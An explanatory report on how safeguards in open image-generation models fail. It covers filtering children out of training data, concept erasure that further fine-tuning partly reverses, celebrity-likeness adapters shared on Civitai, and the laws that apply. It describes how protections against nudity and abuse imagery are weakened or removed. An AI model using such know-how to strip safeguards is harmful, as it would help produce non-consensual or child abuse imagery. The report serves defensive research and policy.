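Even filtering the training data, seemingly the most thorough safeguard, can leave a model able to produce harmful images. Filters miss some images, and a model can combine things it learned from separate pictures.

Image models are useful partly because they can combine concepts they learned separately. A model trained on pictures of red cars and blue bicycles can draw a red bicycle. A model trained without any pictures of stabbings may still be able to draw one if it has learned what people, knives and blood look like. Erasing the word "stabbing" from a trained model also leaves those component concepts in place.

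Child sexual abuse material is the most serious case. Removing known abuse images from the training data isn't enough if the model also learns from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography. Child-safety organisations, including Thorn, therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations. Black Forest Labs describes filtering nudity and pornography out of its training data.

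Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested how well filtering out pictures of children works. They compared more than 20 automated ways of detecting children in captioned pictures, and the best detected 94 per cent. A filter that accurate would leave six million pictures of children in a dataset that started with 100 million. The best detectors were also expensive to run.

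The team then trained models with the design of Stable Diffusion 1 on filtered and unfiltered data. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless stand-in for abuse imagery, a child wearing glasses, and had people judge whether the pictures showed one. After filtering, it took only a few more attempts to produce the stand-in. Further training removed most of that protection, and they found that a model could learn the missing concept this way even after perfect filtering. They conclude that current filtering of children gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

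The test used a single stand-in and models much smaller in scope than a commercial release, so the exact number of attempts may differ for commercial models. The weakness probably still applies to them, because it comes from the way image models combine concepts. Like the developers of Stable Diffusion, the team trained only the denoising network from scratch and used an existing text encoder that had already learned from unfiltered data.

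Filtering also made the models worse at drawing playgrounds, and they produced fewer young women when the prompt asked for a woman or a mother. A more drastic filter would remove all people from the training data. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers did this and then couldn't get it to draw a person with any prompt. This is effective against simple requests, but few people would want a model with that limitation.

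### How suppressed concepts return

People often fine-tune open models for harmless reasons, such as teaching them a drawing style, but this can accidentally damage a safeguard. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and with SDD, a related fine-tuning method. They then trained the edited models further on three sets of cartoon-style pictures: Pokémon, characters from the series *Naruto*, and anime drawings closer to the line between safe and unsafe. The team checked all the training pictures by hand, and none openly showed nudity.

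The table shows the share of images in which a detector found exposed body parts, averaged over the three sets. The test prompts either asked for nudity outright or hinted at it. The last column shows the results with the team's own remedy, Modular LoRA.

| Model | Before further training | After ordinary training | After training with Modular LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 56.5% | 50.8% | – |
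| ESD, edit to the full weights | 11.5% | 27.4% | – |
| ESD, edit as a LoRA adapter | 4.5% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| SDD, edit to the full weights | 4.3% | 24.8% | – |
| SDD, edit as a LoRA adapter | 3.7% | 29.1% | 1.8% |

Nudity partly returned in every edited model. Before the cartoon training, the ESD adapter kept the nudity rate 52 percentage points below the unedited model's. Afterwards the gap was 34 points, so about two-thirds of the reduction remained. The SDD adapter had suppressed nudity slightly more at first, but only about two-fifths of its reduction remained. More nudity returned when the training pictures were closer to the erased concept. With the ESD adapter, the rate was 12.0 per cent after training on Pokémon and 25.3 per cent after training on the third set.

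Other kinds of harmful content returned to an even greater extent. The team applied ESD to harmful content in general and tested it with Six-CD's harm prompts. The adapter version of the edit had lowered the share of images that Q16 flagged from 82.0 to 41.4 per cent. After the cartoon training, the share rose to 66.6 per cent, compared with 79.7 per cent for an unedited model with the same training, so about a third of the protection was left. Kim and colleagues also report the problem for MACE, but they didn't test UCE or AlignGuard.

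A similar effect appeared in FLUX.1, the predecessor of FLUX.2. When the prompt mentioned an artist's signature, the model drew one in 3 per cent of images before training on the Pokémon pictures and in 25 per cent afterwards, although those pictures contained no signatures. This result is harder to interpret because Black Forest Labs hadn't disclosed how it had aligned FLUX.1. The model may have learned to leave out signatures from safety training or from training on attractive pictures.

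Kim and colleagues attribute the return of nudity to what the model learns in the new training. In their experiments, nudity became more common early on, before the model had picked up the cartoon style, and the new adapter had learned something like the reverse of the safety edit. To see how this could happen, suppose that one weight is 0.50 in the original model, the safety edit lowers it to 0.30, and the best value for drawing cartoons is 0.55. Ordinary training raises the weight by 0.25, and 0.20 of that increase cancels the safety edit.

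### Merging the safeguard or keeping it separate

Modular LoRA keeps the safety edit as a separate adapter and takes it off while the model learns the new style. The user then adds both changes to the original weights:

$$W^{*} = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{ft}}^{*}$$

Here W₀ is the original weights, ΔW_safe is the safety adapter and ΔW*_ft is the change learned without that adapter. In the example, training now starts from 0.50 and adds only 0.05. The finished weight is 0.50 − 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.35, which preserves most of the safety edit. In the team's tests, Modular LoRA kept nudity close to its earlier level, and the models learned new subjects about as well as with ordinary training.

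But the method requires access to the unprotected weights, W₀. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can use it without giving them W₀. The requirement conflicts with Liu and colleagues' advice to publish only the merged weights.

Following this advice makes deliberate removal harder but exposes harmless users to the accident that Kim and colleagues describe. These users can't take the safety adapter off before training, and they may not notice afterwards that it has stopped working. If the developer publishes the two parts separately, careful users can protect the safeguard, but everyone else gets an unprotected model. Merging seems the better choice for an open release, because anyone who doesn't want a separate adapter can leave it off.

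Users of a merged model could also apply a new safety edit after their own training. This would add little time, since SPEED calculates an edit for Stable Diffusion 1.4 in a few seconds. None of the studies described here tested this approach, and the new edit could damage the style that the user had just trained into the model.

Neither approach affects unprotected models that are already public. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that the base model of Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had over three million downloads a month on Hugging Face more than two years after its release. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it can't withdraw every copy of its own models if someone discovers a weakness after release.

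### What people do with open models

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute measured one kind of misuse by counting models modified to depict a particular real person. On Civitai, a website for sharing image models, they found 34,439 models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". These models had almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Eighty per cent carried the tag for LoRA, which here adds a person to a model instead of removing a concept.

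The team hand-labelled a smaller sample of Stable Diffusion and FLUX versions from Civitai and Hugging Face, which included 2,083 models of identifiable people. Of those people, 96 per cent were women, and the team found no sign that anyone depicted had consented. Models of real people made up 7 per cent of the Stable Diffusion versions and 29 per cent of the FLUX versions. By December 2024, they accounted for 44 per cent of new FLUX adapters on Civitai.

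These figures don't measure how many harmful images people made. One download can lead to thousands of images or none, and the count leaves out privately shared models. People may also use many of the models for ordinary portraits. About 15 per cent of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2 per cent "nude", but Civitai's rules gave makers a reason to avoid such tags.

Erasing celebrities' names from the original model would do little to prevent this kind of misuse. The makers of these adapters teach the model a face from photographs, and some of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, so the original model had probably never learned their names. MACE and SPEED, with their lists of 100 celebrities, instead address the case where someone types a famous name into the released model. Suppressing nudity is more relevant, because a user who adds a face still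 needs a model that can draw a nude body.

Open video models raise the same concerns. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces most AI-generated sexual video online to a few open models, which people modify and share through a small number of platforms. It concludes that developers contribute to foreseeable harm when they train realistic video models without effective filtering, add too few safeguards and then publish the weights. It also holds platforms responsible if they wait for complaints instead of looking for abusive models themselves.

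Platforms already had rules against much of this when Hawkins and colleagues did their count. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people shown, yet the team found almost 200 models of real people there. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but didn't clearly ban models that could make them, as long as the sample images were decent. It enforced its rules on children more strictly. The researchers found no models designed for realistic pictures of minors, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for abuse imagery. In May 2025, Civitai banned all models and images of real people. The ban removed a major public source but didn't affect copies that people had already downloaded.

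Misuse of hosted services is a separate problem, because the company running the service sees every request and can change its safeguards at any time. Black Forest Labs filters prompts, uploaded pictures and results on its own service, and it can ban users. But a company can fail to use these powers. In January 2026, X restricted its Grok image tool after users had made sexualised pictures of real people with it. Misuse of hosted services and misuse of open models can overlap, since some websites run open models for their customers and offer to add a person's likeness with one click. The website's owner controls such a service, not the model's developer.

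### Accidental, casual and determined users

The evidence that safeguards work is strongest for users who get harmful images by accident. These users leave the filters on and don't reword a prompt that fails. The I2P prompts roughly match this kind of use, and AlignGuard cut the share of flagged images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced from them by about two-thirds. The published tests of FLUX.2 are weaker evidence about accidental use, since Cinder wrote its prompts to provoke forbidden images.

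People who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes and want to keep its safeguards also belong in this group. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that these users should test the model again after fine-tuning, even if their training images contain nothing harmful.

A casual user asks for a harmful image but won't retrain anything. Here a safeguard has to withstand repeated requests. Creţu and colleagues describe this with a simple formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

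$$1-(1-r)^n$$

Suppose a safeguard lowers r, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 40 to 4 per cent. A user who tries once will probably fail, but one who tries 20 times has a 56 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If r falls to 0.4 per cent, that chance drops to 8 per cent. Reductions that look similar in a benchmark can therefore differ a lot in practice, and the percentage reduction that Black Forest Labs reports isn't enough to calculate the chance of success over repeated attempts.

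Tests that use only a concept's name overstate how well a safeguard works against casual users, since MACE was far less effective in EMMA's tests when prompts described harmful content without naming it. Casual users can also avoid the safeguard by choosing an older model or one that someone else has already modified.

Creţu and colleagues propose that restoring an unwanted ability should take a determined user about as much effort as training a model from scratch. The filtered models they tested fell far short of that standard. BLOCK's developers describe their edit as permanent but didn't test it against further training, and Black Forest Labs says its evaluation couldn't directly measure resistance to fine-tuning. The company expects its safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing power that an abuser needs. That is plausible, but nobody outside the company can yet say how large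 the increase is.

Determined users also supply modified models to casual users. The 34,439 models on Civitai came from only 2,804 people, one of whom had uploaded 975. On average, each uploader's models had about 5,300 downloads. A safeguard that deters most people from retraining a model has limited effect if the rest can publish their results, so removing modified models from public platforms may matter as much as making them harder to create.

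### Whom the laws bind

The EU has amended its AI Act to ban AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's prohibitions generally bind developers who place an AI system on the EU market and organisations that use one. They don't cover purely private use, which is left to national criminal law. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to prohibited practices. It is less clear how the bans will apply to a developer who publishes only weights, because under the Act a model is one component of an AI system.

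In the UK, making or possessing realistic AI-generated images of child sexual abuse was already a crime. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, adds an offence of creating, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to produce such images. The offence can apply to a user who retrains a model for this purpose or to someone who distributes the result, but it does not target general-purpose image models.

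The bill also lets the government authorise developers and child-protection organisations to test whether a model can produce abuse imagery. Without this permission, a tester who generated such imagery could be committing a crime. Creţu and colleagues used a harmless stand-in for the same reason, which leaves some doubt about how well their results apply to actual abuse imagery.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, online platforms that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This duty covers images, so it probably doesn't require a platform to remove a model that could produce them. The Act places no duty on the developers of image models, and it doesn't cover someone who makes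 such an image and keeps it private.
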